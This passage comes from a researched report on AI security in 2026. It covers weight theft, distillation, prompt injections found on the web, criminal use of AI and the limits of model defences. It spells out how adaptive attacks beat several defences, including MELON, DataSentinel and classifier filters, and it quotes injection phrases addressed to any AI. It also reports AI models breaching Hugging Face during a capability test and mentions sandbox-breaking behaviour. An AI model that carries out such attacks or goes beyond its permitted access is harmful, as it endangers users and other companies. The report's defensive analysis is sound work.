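On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing hub Hugging Face reported that someone had broken into its systems. The following week, according to Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI said that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking abilities. The models had been looking for information that would help them in the test. *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*, in the Hindustan Times, adds that the intrusion reached internal datasets and company credentials, and that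 Hugging Face did not yet know whether it had affected customers' data. RAND's levels assume human attackers with different budgets, but in this case a provider's own test put another company at risk.

### Copying a model without breaking in

A competitor can copy much of what a model does through distillation, by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

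The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest user could produce in a few months. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on the number of requests from one set of credentials, but an attacker can get round it by opening more accounts. The provider can't stop answering questions, because that is its business, so it has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together.

Distillation is less serious than theft of the weights, because the competitor gets a different model with some of the same abilities. The provider loses part of its lead, but no customer data are taken. Distillation may also weaken security indirectly, since Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that models distilled from the same teacher become easier to break with the same attacks.

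### What would limit the damage

Giving fewer people access leaves a thief fewer people to bribe, blackmail or impersonate. If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling under an attacker's control in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent with 1,000 people and about 5 percent with 50. If copying the weights also requires a second person's approval, the attacker has to control two of them, and the chances fall to about 26 percent and 0.1 percent.

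The calculation assumes that people fail independently, but a hacker who gets into one employee's laptop may use it to reach a colleague's. Two-person approval also helps against careless or angry insiders, and it could have stopped a single person from changing Grok's instructions. It slows research, though, and RAND's experts disagreed over how tightly to restrict access. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

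A company can soften this trade-off by giving researchers a narrow software interface that lets them work with the model without copying it. It can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. But a busy service might need to send data a hundred times faster, and at that rate the copy would take under three hours. The experts disagreed about this limit too, with some calling it extremely useful and others calling it ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

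They agreed much more on *confidential computing*. Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and during transfer, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder who controls the machine can read them then. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the data in protected memory that even the machine's administrator can't read, and the key holder releases the decryption key only to hardware that proves it is running approved software. RAND described the technology in mid-2024 as promising but not ready for commercial use. It protects only against copying the weights, so a criminal with a customer's password could still use the model, and a competitor could still distil it.

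Replacing outside software is a less certain improvement. According to Mathur, Anthropic is using Claude to help write its own substitutes for packages made by others. This removes the route TeamPCP used to reach OpenAI. But RAND advises companies at the lowest security level against building their own security tools, because these companies are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. Its recommendation to use software from inside the company or from extremely reliable sources applies only at SL5. Anthropic's plan therefore depends on checking the new code as carefully as a large community checks a popular package.

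Customers can protect themselves against outages with a second provider. If each provider is down 0.5 percent of the time, a customer with one provider loses about 44 hours of service a year. A customer who can switch instantly between two loses only the time when both are down, about 13 minutes a year if the failures are independent. The failures often won't be independent, because both providers may rent computers from the same cloud company. Customers with two providers also have to test their instructions on both models, which may react differently to the same prompt injection.

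Using a second provider increases the risk of theft, since two companies hold the customer's data. Customers who wanted to depend less on one provider could also end up depending on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to several AI services, whose package TeamPCP poisoned. Customers can avoid part of the added risk by sending the backup provider no data until they need to use it. Open models make switching easier because several companies can run the same weights.

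### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places the most direct duty on providers. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

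The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter have to state which attackers their defences should stop, including outside criminals, insiders and any others they expect. That goal is close to RAND's SL3. Whether a company also has to plan for foreign intelligence services depends on how capable its models are and which attackers it expects. Signatories also promise to report serious breaches involving a model, such as theft of its weights, within five days.

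Data-protection law covers customers' conversations instead. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that loses personal data normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection. Amodei has asked for stricter rules, including ones that would give independent evaluators the same access as employees and let regulators block a model's training or release.

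Another RAND study looked at how industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care get companies to follow security standards. It found that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. Compliance is especially hard to check for model weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the company may not notice the theft.

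## Are real attackers already going after widely used models?

The criminals who reached Mercor and OpenAI in 2026 used malicious software packages and stolen log-ins, without having to fool a model. Researchers found most of the known flaws in assistants, such as EchoLeak, and reported them to the makers. These cases are weak evidence for the 2021 prediction that widely used models would become prime targets. The evidence would be stronger if criminals or governments attacked the models themselves and chose the popular ones.

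### Planted instructions on the web

Prompt injections on public web pages are the easiest kind to count, because anyone can collect the pages. Google and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, both published studies of them in 2026. Google has its own assistant, Gemini, to defend, and Palo Alto Networks sells web filters, a protected browser and tools for securing AI. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a third set of figures, based on prompts instead of web pages. Check Point sells firewalls and other defences.

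| Who counted | What they searched | What they counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, March 2026 | Data from the company's own monitoring of the web | Pages with instructions aimed at an AI | 12 numbered cases, and a scam page first reported in December 2025 |
| Google, April 2026 | Monthly copies of 2 to 3 billion pages in Common Crawl | Instructions aimed at an AI that looked out of place | Malicious ones up 32 percent from November 2025 to February 2026 |
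| Check Point Research, July 2026 | Prompts that the company observes | Longer malicious prompts | Up about fivefold from March to May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of prompts |

Unit 42's cases range from pranks to attempted theft. One blog contains a hidden instruction for any AI to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Four of the twelve cases try to get an agent to spend money, for instance by sending $5,000 to a PayPal account or buying a pair of running shoes. Two contain orders to delete data. Unit 42 graded each case by what the attacker wanted, because defenders rarely see which injections succeed. An order to "delete your database" therefore counts as critical even if no AI has obeyed it. In the largest group of detections, 28.6 percent, the attacker only wanted the AI to produce something irrelevant. Unit 42 didn't report how many pages its percentages were based on, so they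 don't show how common the attacks are.

Google first searched web pages for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the hits were articles explaining prompt injection, so it had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results. The passages that remained were mostly pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and notices telling AI systems to stay away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data and did not see significant use of the methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also found commands to delete a user's files, which it thought unlikely to work.

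The 32 percent rise is harder to interpret because Google did not publish the counts. At that pace the number would double in about seven and a half months, though three months is a short period to project from. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and it would never include an e-mail like the one in EchoLeak.

Check Point reported a fivefold rise in detections of long malicious prompts, which it links to indirect injection because attacks hidden in documents and web pages tend to be longer. That is plausible, but users pasting long jailbreaks into chats would also raise the count, and a better detector or a new group of customers might too. If these detections made up nearly 1 percent of prompts in May, they made up about 0.2 percent, or one in 500, in March. Check Point's press release called the rise "consistent with" indirect prompt injection becoming routine, but its marketing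 page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* makes the firmer claim, in its headline, that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold.

### What criminals use it for

The clearest criminal uses so far are attempts to get past an AI used as a safeguard. The scam page from December 2025 sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Its author hid 24 injections in the page to make any AI that reviews advertisements approve it. Some were in invisible text, some in several languages, and some in code that assembled the message after the page loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an ad checker in real use.

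Check Point Research reported phishing e-mails containing invisible text meant to mislead AI-powered mail filters. It also found the first known malware with a message addressed to the AI tools that analyse suspicious files. According to BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques*, that attempt failed. Criminals who fool these tools benefit immediately, because the scam or malware reaches its victims.

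*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Google had attributed the low quality of the attacks it found partly to the difficulty of carrying them out, which ready-made tools would reduce. But developing these tools does not mean that criminals have used them to steal anything.

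Criminals already have a mature market for tools that use AI against people. According to Check Point Research, phishing kits now come with a language model whose safety rules the seller has bypassed, and automated voice agents phone victims to obtain their one-time passcodes. Most attackers prefer jailbroken mainstream models to models they run themselves. They increasingly bypass the safety rules by planting a configuration file that an agent loads and trusts in every session.

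In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, a single operator used Claude Code to break in and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. According to industry reports cited by Check Point, the AI carried out 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. So popular models do attract criminals, but mainly as tools. The 2021 argument was about harm to the applications built on a model, whereas the Mexican agencies could be attacked whether or not they were customers of Anthropic or OpenAI.

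### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record was $1.5 billion, stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

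The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's own account of the attack. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who their colleagues were. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer, and after two interviews they sent a programming assignment containing malware. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that Binance's security software did not detect the malware.

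On 20 October the attackers used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices. One of these devices had permission to deploy containers (packaged programs that run on a company's servers). Nine days later they used that permission to start their own container, which gave them access to the service that signs payments. NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack* reports that five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets and will cover customers' losses.

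The signing keys never leaked. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, pointed out in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that Binance's own systems had signed the withdrawals. Like Tymshare's compiler, the signing service used its legitimate authority on behalf of someone unauthorised.

Opinions on the role of AI changed within a week. On the day after the theft, Magalhaes saw no sign that anyone had used AI. At about the same time, *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, quoted Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, as saying that AI was "turbocharging" hackers' ability to find flaws in cryptocurrency systems. The analytics firm Chainalysis had inferred automation from thousands of laundering transactions in a short period, but ordinary scripts can also automate transactions.

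Binance's report of 3 November then revealed that the attackers had used the company's own AI, a role for AI that this debate had missed. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, called this the new aspect of the attack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. Segal noted that nothing else in the attack needed a language model. The attackers otherwise relied on doctored software, a fake job offer, reused log-in details and permissions that let engineers deploy too much.

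Segal's reading fits the known facts best. The tool gave the attackers a way from one computer to two others, and the deployment permission let them use that access to steal. How they got the tool to do this is less clear. Binance spoke of "compromised internal AI tooling", while ITPro described a flaw. Since the attackers already controlled an employee's computer, they might have used the tool as that employee, without any prompt injection. They chose Binance for its money and the tool because it was within reach, so the popularity of the underlying model probably didn't matter.

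### Popularity or privilege?

O'Donnell's model of Windows and the Mac assumed that every computer was worth the same to a criminal. That assumption fails for assistants, because some can only display text and others can move money. An attacker's expected gain from a planted text is roughly

gain = *n* × *p* × *v*,

where *n* is the number of times an assistant reads the text, *p* is the chance that it works, and *v* is the value of one success.

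Suppose, with invented numbers, that a popular chat assistant reads an attacker's text a million times and follows its instructions 0.5 percent of the time. The assistant can only recommend a product, so each success is worth a dollar, and the attacker gains $5,000. A specialist agent that pays invoices reads the text only 2,000 times, but it follows the instructions 10 percent of the time and each success is worth $500. The attacker gains $100,000 from the agent, 20 times as much from 1/500 as many readings.

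Privilege and weak defences explain the Binance theft better than popularity does. The attacks on mail filters and ad checkers also target systems whose mistakes are valuable to attackers. Popularity mattered more in the LiteLLM attack, where one poisoned package reached thousands of companies, but that package was ordinary software, not a model.

People who plant prompt injections on web pages often don't target a particular product. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes live examples whose aims include fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. The security company found them by searching for phrases such as "If you are an LLM", which are addressed to any model that reads the page. A popular assistant will process more of these injections only because it reads more pages.

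Testing the prediction properly would require the number of attacks on each product, adjusted for how many users it has and what it is allowed to do. Unit 42 and Google sorted the attacks by purpose, but that doesn't show which products the attackers meant to target. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about operating systems: attackers go where a successful attack is rewarding, and a large user base is one of several things that can make it so.

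### Losses that nobody counts

Known losses probably understate the total. Analysts could trace the Binance theft because cryptocurrency transactions appear on a public ledger, but a copied document stays in its folder. An employee targeted through EchoLeak would have seen a broken image at most. If a stolen contract turned up elsewhere, the company might blame its own staff. Check Point Research classed 4 percent of the prompts it observed as high risk for exposing sensitive data, up from 2 percent a year earlier, and most of those leaks would need no attacker.

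Investigators can also miss the part that AI played. One developer used AI to build VoidLink, an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked computers, in under a week. According to Check Point, the use of AI was discovered only because the operator made a mistake. Segal notes that victims may also delay reporting an attack. For example, an employee who fell for a fake job interview on a work computer would have to admit to looking for another job.

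No common system collects cases of attacks on AI systems. European reporting duties leave gaps, and a firm whose AI assistant sent a price list to a stranger may not have to report it to anyone. Incident databases rely largely on the press and mix attacks on AI systems with other incidents involving AI. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, links AI to more than $600 million in thefts. The monitor drew the entry from a news article and classed the thefts as AI incidents because the criminals had used AI, for example to make deepfakes. A count of such entries would therefore be a poor measure of how often attackers target AI systems.

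The public figures overcount attacks, because security companies have a commercial interest in high numbers and many of the attempts are pranks. They also undercount successful thefts, which are the attacks most likely to stay hidden.

### What experts expect

With so few confirmed losses, expectations about future ones rest on judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The experts assessed 24 risks, including "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this risk to include weaknesses in software toolchains and hardware as well as in AI systems.

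The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was at least 5 percent for every risk. Only five risks stayed above 10 percent, and attacks on AI systems were not among them, so their average was between 5 and 10 percent. The average for people using AI as a weapon, including in cyberattacks, was 12 percent with precautions and 21 percent without. This gap fits the record so far, since criminals have used models far more than they have attacked them.

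The panel judged finance highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. It considered the suppliers of computing power and data fairly safe from most AI risks, but not from these attacks. The Binance theft fits the judgement about finance, though the $6.3 billion loss is only about one-sixteenth of the catastrophic threshold.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the participants are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The percentages are therefore a better guide to how concerned the panel was than to how often catastrophes will happen. The last round closed before Unit 42, Google and Check Point published their counts.

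## Can the model itself be made to resist attack?

In the hopeful half of their 2021 argument, Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li said that if a provider could make its model hard to fool, it would protect thousands of applications whose makers could not afford to do that work themselves. This holds only if the model still resists attackers who have studied the protection and adapted to it.

### How providers harden a model

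In *adversarial training*, the developer collects attacks that have worked, runs them against the model, and adjusts the weights to make a safe response more likely. For a jailbreak, the safe response is usually a refusal. For a prompt injection, the model should ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Otherwise, anyone could disable an office assistant by e-mailing it a planted instruction.

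*Instruction ranking* teaches the model whose instructions count. The developer's system instructions usually come first and the user's requests next, while text from e-mails, web pages and tools should count only as information. Training uses conversations in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. In a version called StruQ, the software separates instructions from data with reserved markers, and the model learns to follow only the instruction part. A related method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer answers that ignore a planted instruction over answers that obey it.

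A kernel looks up a program's permissions in records that the program can't change. A model has to infer each passage's rank from the text it reads, so an attacker can write text that imitates a higher rank.

*Classifiers* are separate models that screen requests, answers or both. The provider can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, but someone who poisons the classifier's training data can plant a backdoor in it.

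### Twelve defences and attackers who studied them

Designers had mostly tested such defences on fixed lists of old attacks, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The fourteen researchers, including Tramèr, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

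In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes a batch of texts, scores each by how the protected model reacts, and uses the best to write the next batch. The team ran this cycle in four ways. They calculated promising changes from a model's weights, as Zou and colleagues had done with their suffixes. They trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it for successes. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the best texts found so far. Finally, they ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence they chose the method they expected to work best, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

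| Defence | How it works | Success of the automatic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a system prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
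| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A classifier screens the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A classifier screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests the text with a hidden question | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On a fixed set of attacks, MetaSecAlign had let through 2 percent, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 percent.

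Successful attackers adapted their texts to the defence. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so one attacker described the harmful steps as a check that the model had to complete before it could carry out that request. Against StruQ, the attacker disguised the text as a system message to give it the highest rank. To get past the Protect AI filter, an attacker wrote that a new company policy required anyone who moved a meeting to delete a certain tracking file. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block much ordinary office mail.

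Defeating MELON took a cleverer attack. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs produce the same action, the outside text must have caused it. The attack added a note telling any system summarising the text to ignore the instructions in it and just summarise, so the harmful action appeared only in the real run.

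These results show what a determined attacker can do, and the team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. In some tests the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending e-mails would not see. Readers can't use the success rates to rank the defences, because the team tested each defence with its designers' own test. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human contestants collectively broke every case.

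Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted instructions that Google found on the web in 2026 were unsophisticated.

### The hidden question

Data Sentinel belongs to a family of defences called *known-answer detection*, which finds planted instructions by testing whether a model follows them. Before the assistant reads an e-mail, the software gives the e-mail to a separate detector model, preceded by an instruction such as "Repeat DGDSGNH once while ignoring the following text". If the e-mail contains a planted instruction, the detector should follow that instead and fail to repeat the code. If the detector repeats the code, the software treats the e-mail as clean.

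*DataSentinel* (2025) trained the detector to be especially easy to distract, which made it almost perfect against existing attacks. The paper also tested adaptive attacks. In one, a program searched for text that would make the detector output the code, but the attacker did not know the code, and the attack failed.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, noticed that an attacker doesn't need to know the code. It is in the same context window as the e-mail, so the e-mail can refer to it. Their attack tells the model to follow an instruction to repeat something if the prompt contains one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector finds such an instruction, repeats the code and lets the e-mail through. The assistant finds none and carries out the attacker's task. The defence detected as few as 1.5 percent of these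 attacks, and the assistant carried out the attacker's task up to 88 percent of the time.

Training the detector to be easily fooled made matters worse, since it also became more likely to follow the attacker's conditional instruction. The designers' own adaptive attack had failed because it targeted the secrecy of the code, the part they had protected.

### Training against an attacker that learns

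Older research on image recognition gives one reason for optimism. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection, but models became meaningfully more robust when developers generated new attacks during training. Several teams have since tried the equivalent for language models.

He and colleagues argue that earlier defences learn what an injection looks like, so an attacker can reword the text while keeping the same goal. They also note that the training examples for these defences come from a handful of templates. Their method, RETA, first trains an attacker model against the unprotected target. The attacker earns a reward for each success and another for using a new strategy, because otherwise it would keep repeating the same one.

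The team then trains the target on all the successful attacks. Before each action, the target has to reason in writing about whether the action follows from the user's request, the one part of the conversation the attacker can't change. It earns rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, for completing the user's, and for the quality of this reasoning.

The team tested the result with six adaptive attacks on 40 cases that had proved vulnerable, using two small open models.

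| Model | Attack success without a defence | With RETA | Ordinary tasks completed without a defence | With RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 2.9% | 61.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 3.8% | 48.5% | 45.4% |

With RETA, seven of 240 attempts succeeded on Qwen and nine on Llama. The most effective of the six attacks, a version of the search program that Nasr's team had used, succeeded in 7.5 percent of cases on Qwen. By contrast, PIGuard let through 3.3 percent of fixed attacks on Qwen but 33.8 percent of adaptive ones, about as many as got through with no defence.

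The same experiments also give a reason to doubt that RETA would work as well elsewhere. In them, MetaSecAlign let through only 12.5 percent of the adaptive attacks on Qwen and 5 percent on Llama, yet Nasr and colleagues broke it 96 percent of the time on different models and cases. RETA's low rates may partly reflect a much milder test, since the six attacks on average took over even the unprotected models only 32 and 14 percent of the time. The tasks also suited RETA because few of them required the agent to follow instructions that it found along the way. A user who asks an assistant to work through a to-do list gives it little to check each action against.

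Researchers now build adaptive attackers into their tests as well. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each version of the model, defended and undefended. The test for browser agents in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) starts from an injection found on a page. If the injection fails, one model works out why, another rewrites the text, and the software resets the browser for the next try.

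### Filters for a few forbidden subjects

Classifiers have worked best when the provider wants to block a narrow range of subjects. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the user's input with one classifier and the model's output with another. Because AI generated the training examples from written rules, the company could respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

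*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways testers got past this version. In the first, they scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it, so the input looked harmless. In the second, they had the model answer in riddles or call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the output looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

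Anthropic's replacement reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Testers tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that would get the model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 to the new one. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, and chance would give two or fewer about one time in five, so these counts are only modest evidence of improvement. Testers did need longer to find a universal jailbreak in the new system, about 100 hours compared with an average of 27 in the old one.

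The new classifier cost 50 percent more to run, so the team put cheap checks in front of it. In the final design, a simple calculation on the main model's internal representations screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go on to a more thorough check. This system cost about one-fortieth as much to run as the new classifier alone. It flagged 0.05 percent of conversations in real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the first generation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the testing programme broke an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

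Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker less accurate answers. Disguising the questions and answers with one technique lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another technique lowered it to 32 percent.

Weapons questions are probably easier to filter than prompt injections, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any wording, whereas an injected request to forward a file may be identical to one the user might have made.

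Outsiders have trouble judging how well such filters work in daily use. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent usage records and found no sign of a serious breach, but only the company can see those records.

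### What the newest scores measure

Success rates for prompt injection have fallen sharply in the providers' latest tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose because they had worked on several models. Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection for this test but left on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within a given number of attempts.

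| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attack best, with a success rate for attackers of 9.2 percent within 15 attempts. For most of the models, the rate was between 24 and 53 percent. These models ran as ordinary public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

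Three months later Google had caught up. In Gray Swan's December 2026 results, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind. Attackers succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

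Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a different test, in which a single jailbreak attempt aimed at chemical weapons succeeds against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 13 percent.

An attack with a low success rate can still succeed many times. Suppose an injected text works 1 percent of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An attacker who sends the text once to each of a million users succeeds about 10,000 times on average. The 63 percent figure assumes independent tries, which are rare in real tests, but the average of 10,000 doesn't depend on that assumption.

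Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07 percent, which would mean about 700 successes in a million. With so few successes, the true average could easily be half or twice that. An attacker would also send whichever text worked, while the average applies to a text picked at random from the benchmark.

The choice of attacks matters just as much. Models that contestants have attacked directly do worse on the benchmark because the attacks were made for them, so Anthropic reports scores only for models that were not targets. The scores therefore measure resistance to attacks made for other models. On an earlier edition of the benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.8 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. Both rates more than doubled in the newer edition, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The test conditions also changed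 slightly, but the newer attacks are the most likely cause.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of work the model does. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 percent when it wrote code, and none when it used other tools. VentureBeat reports that injection safeguards for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the attackers' success rate in screen-based work only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent after 200 attempts.

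### Repairing a model and patching a program

Once a server had Microsoft's patch, Code Red could not infect it, however often the worm tried. But patching was slow, and could leave almost 16,000 machines in a million open to attack after six months.

Suppose a provider retrains a model on its own servers so that a known injection works 1 percent of the time instead of 20. Every customer gets the improvement on the same day, but the injection still takes over about 10,000 assistants in a million. That number stays the same until the provider's next repair, whereas the number of unpatched servers falls every month. The attacker can also reword the injection and try again on assistants that resisted the first version.

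Providers can act fast. In June 2026 a journalist asked the newly released Fable 5 "What is protein?", and its biology filter passed the question to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, the model answered normally, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A provider can just as quickly impose an overcautious filter on every customer. Anthropic has since loosened its filters, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the filters are as robust as before.

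Attacks developed against one model often work on later ones. Anthropic's tests of browser agents use attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and without extra safeguards these still succeed against newer models. A new version can also be easier to attack than the one before, as Opus 4.7 was with malicious images compared with Opus 4.6. Software developers guard against such regressions by rerunning old tests on each new version. Model developers can do the same, but a model that passes an old test may still be vulnerable to a reworded attack. *CoER* (2026) describes a more thorough approach, in which the defender trains against earlier versions of its attacker as well as the current one.

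A repair to one model may also not cover every request, because a different model may answer some of them. When Anthropic's hacking or biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs on Gray Swan's benchmark. The older model resisted attacks just as well there, but a customer's security depends on both models. A company that has downloaded an open model keeps the model's weaknesses until it installs a new version or adds its own defences.

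### Can prompt injection ever be solved?

OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and has compared it to online scams. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion based on how models work. The comparison with scams is fair in that people learn to recognise the common ones while criminals invent others. But a scammer has to persuade each victim separately, whereas one malicious text can work on many copies of the same model.

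Anthropic's falling rates are the best reply to this pessimism. If a successful attack takes thousands of attempts, many criminals will look for easier targets, even though no one can prove the model is safe. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it takes more computing power than anyone has, but not if it takes a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. Attackers are also improving. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned in December that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

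Providers don't rely on the model alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats training, safeguards during use, and monitoring after launch as separate protections. Anthropic checks outside text for injections before Claude acts on it, and in its coding agent a classifier also blocks dangerous actions by default. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both checks independently. That is plausible, because one check examines the text and the other the action, but Nasr and colleagues got past several filters at once with attacks adapted to all of them.

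## Can the surrounding software limit the damage when a model is fooled?

Training and filters make a model harder to fool, but that model, or another one that an attacker can also study, often still decides whether to allow an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that ordinary software should make that decision, without relying on the model to resist attacks. The software's rules should hold whether an attacker has fooled the model, a poisoned web page has planted a backdoor in it, or it has made a mistake, just as an operating system enforces its rules on programs however they behave.

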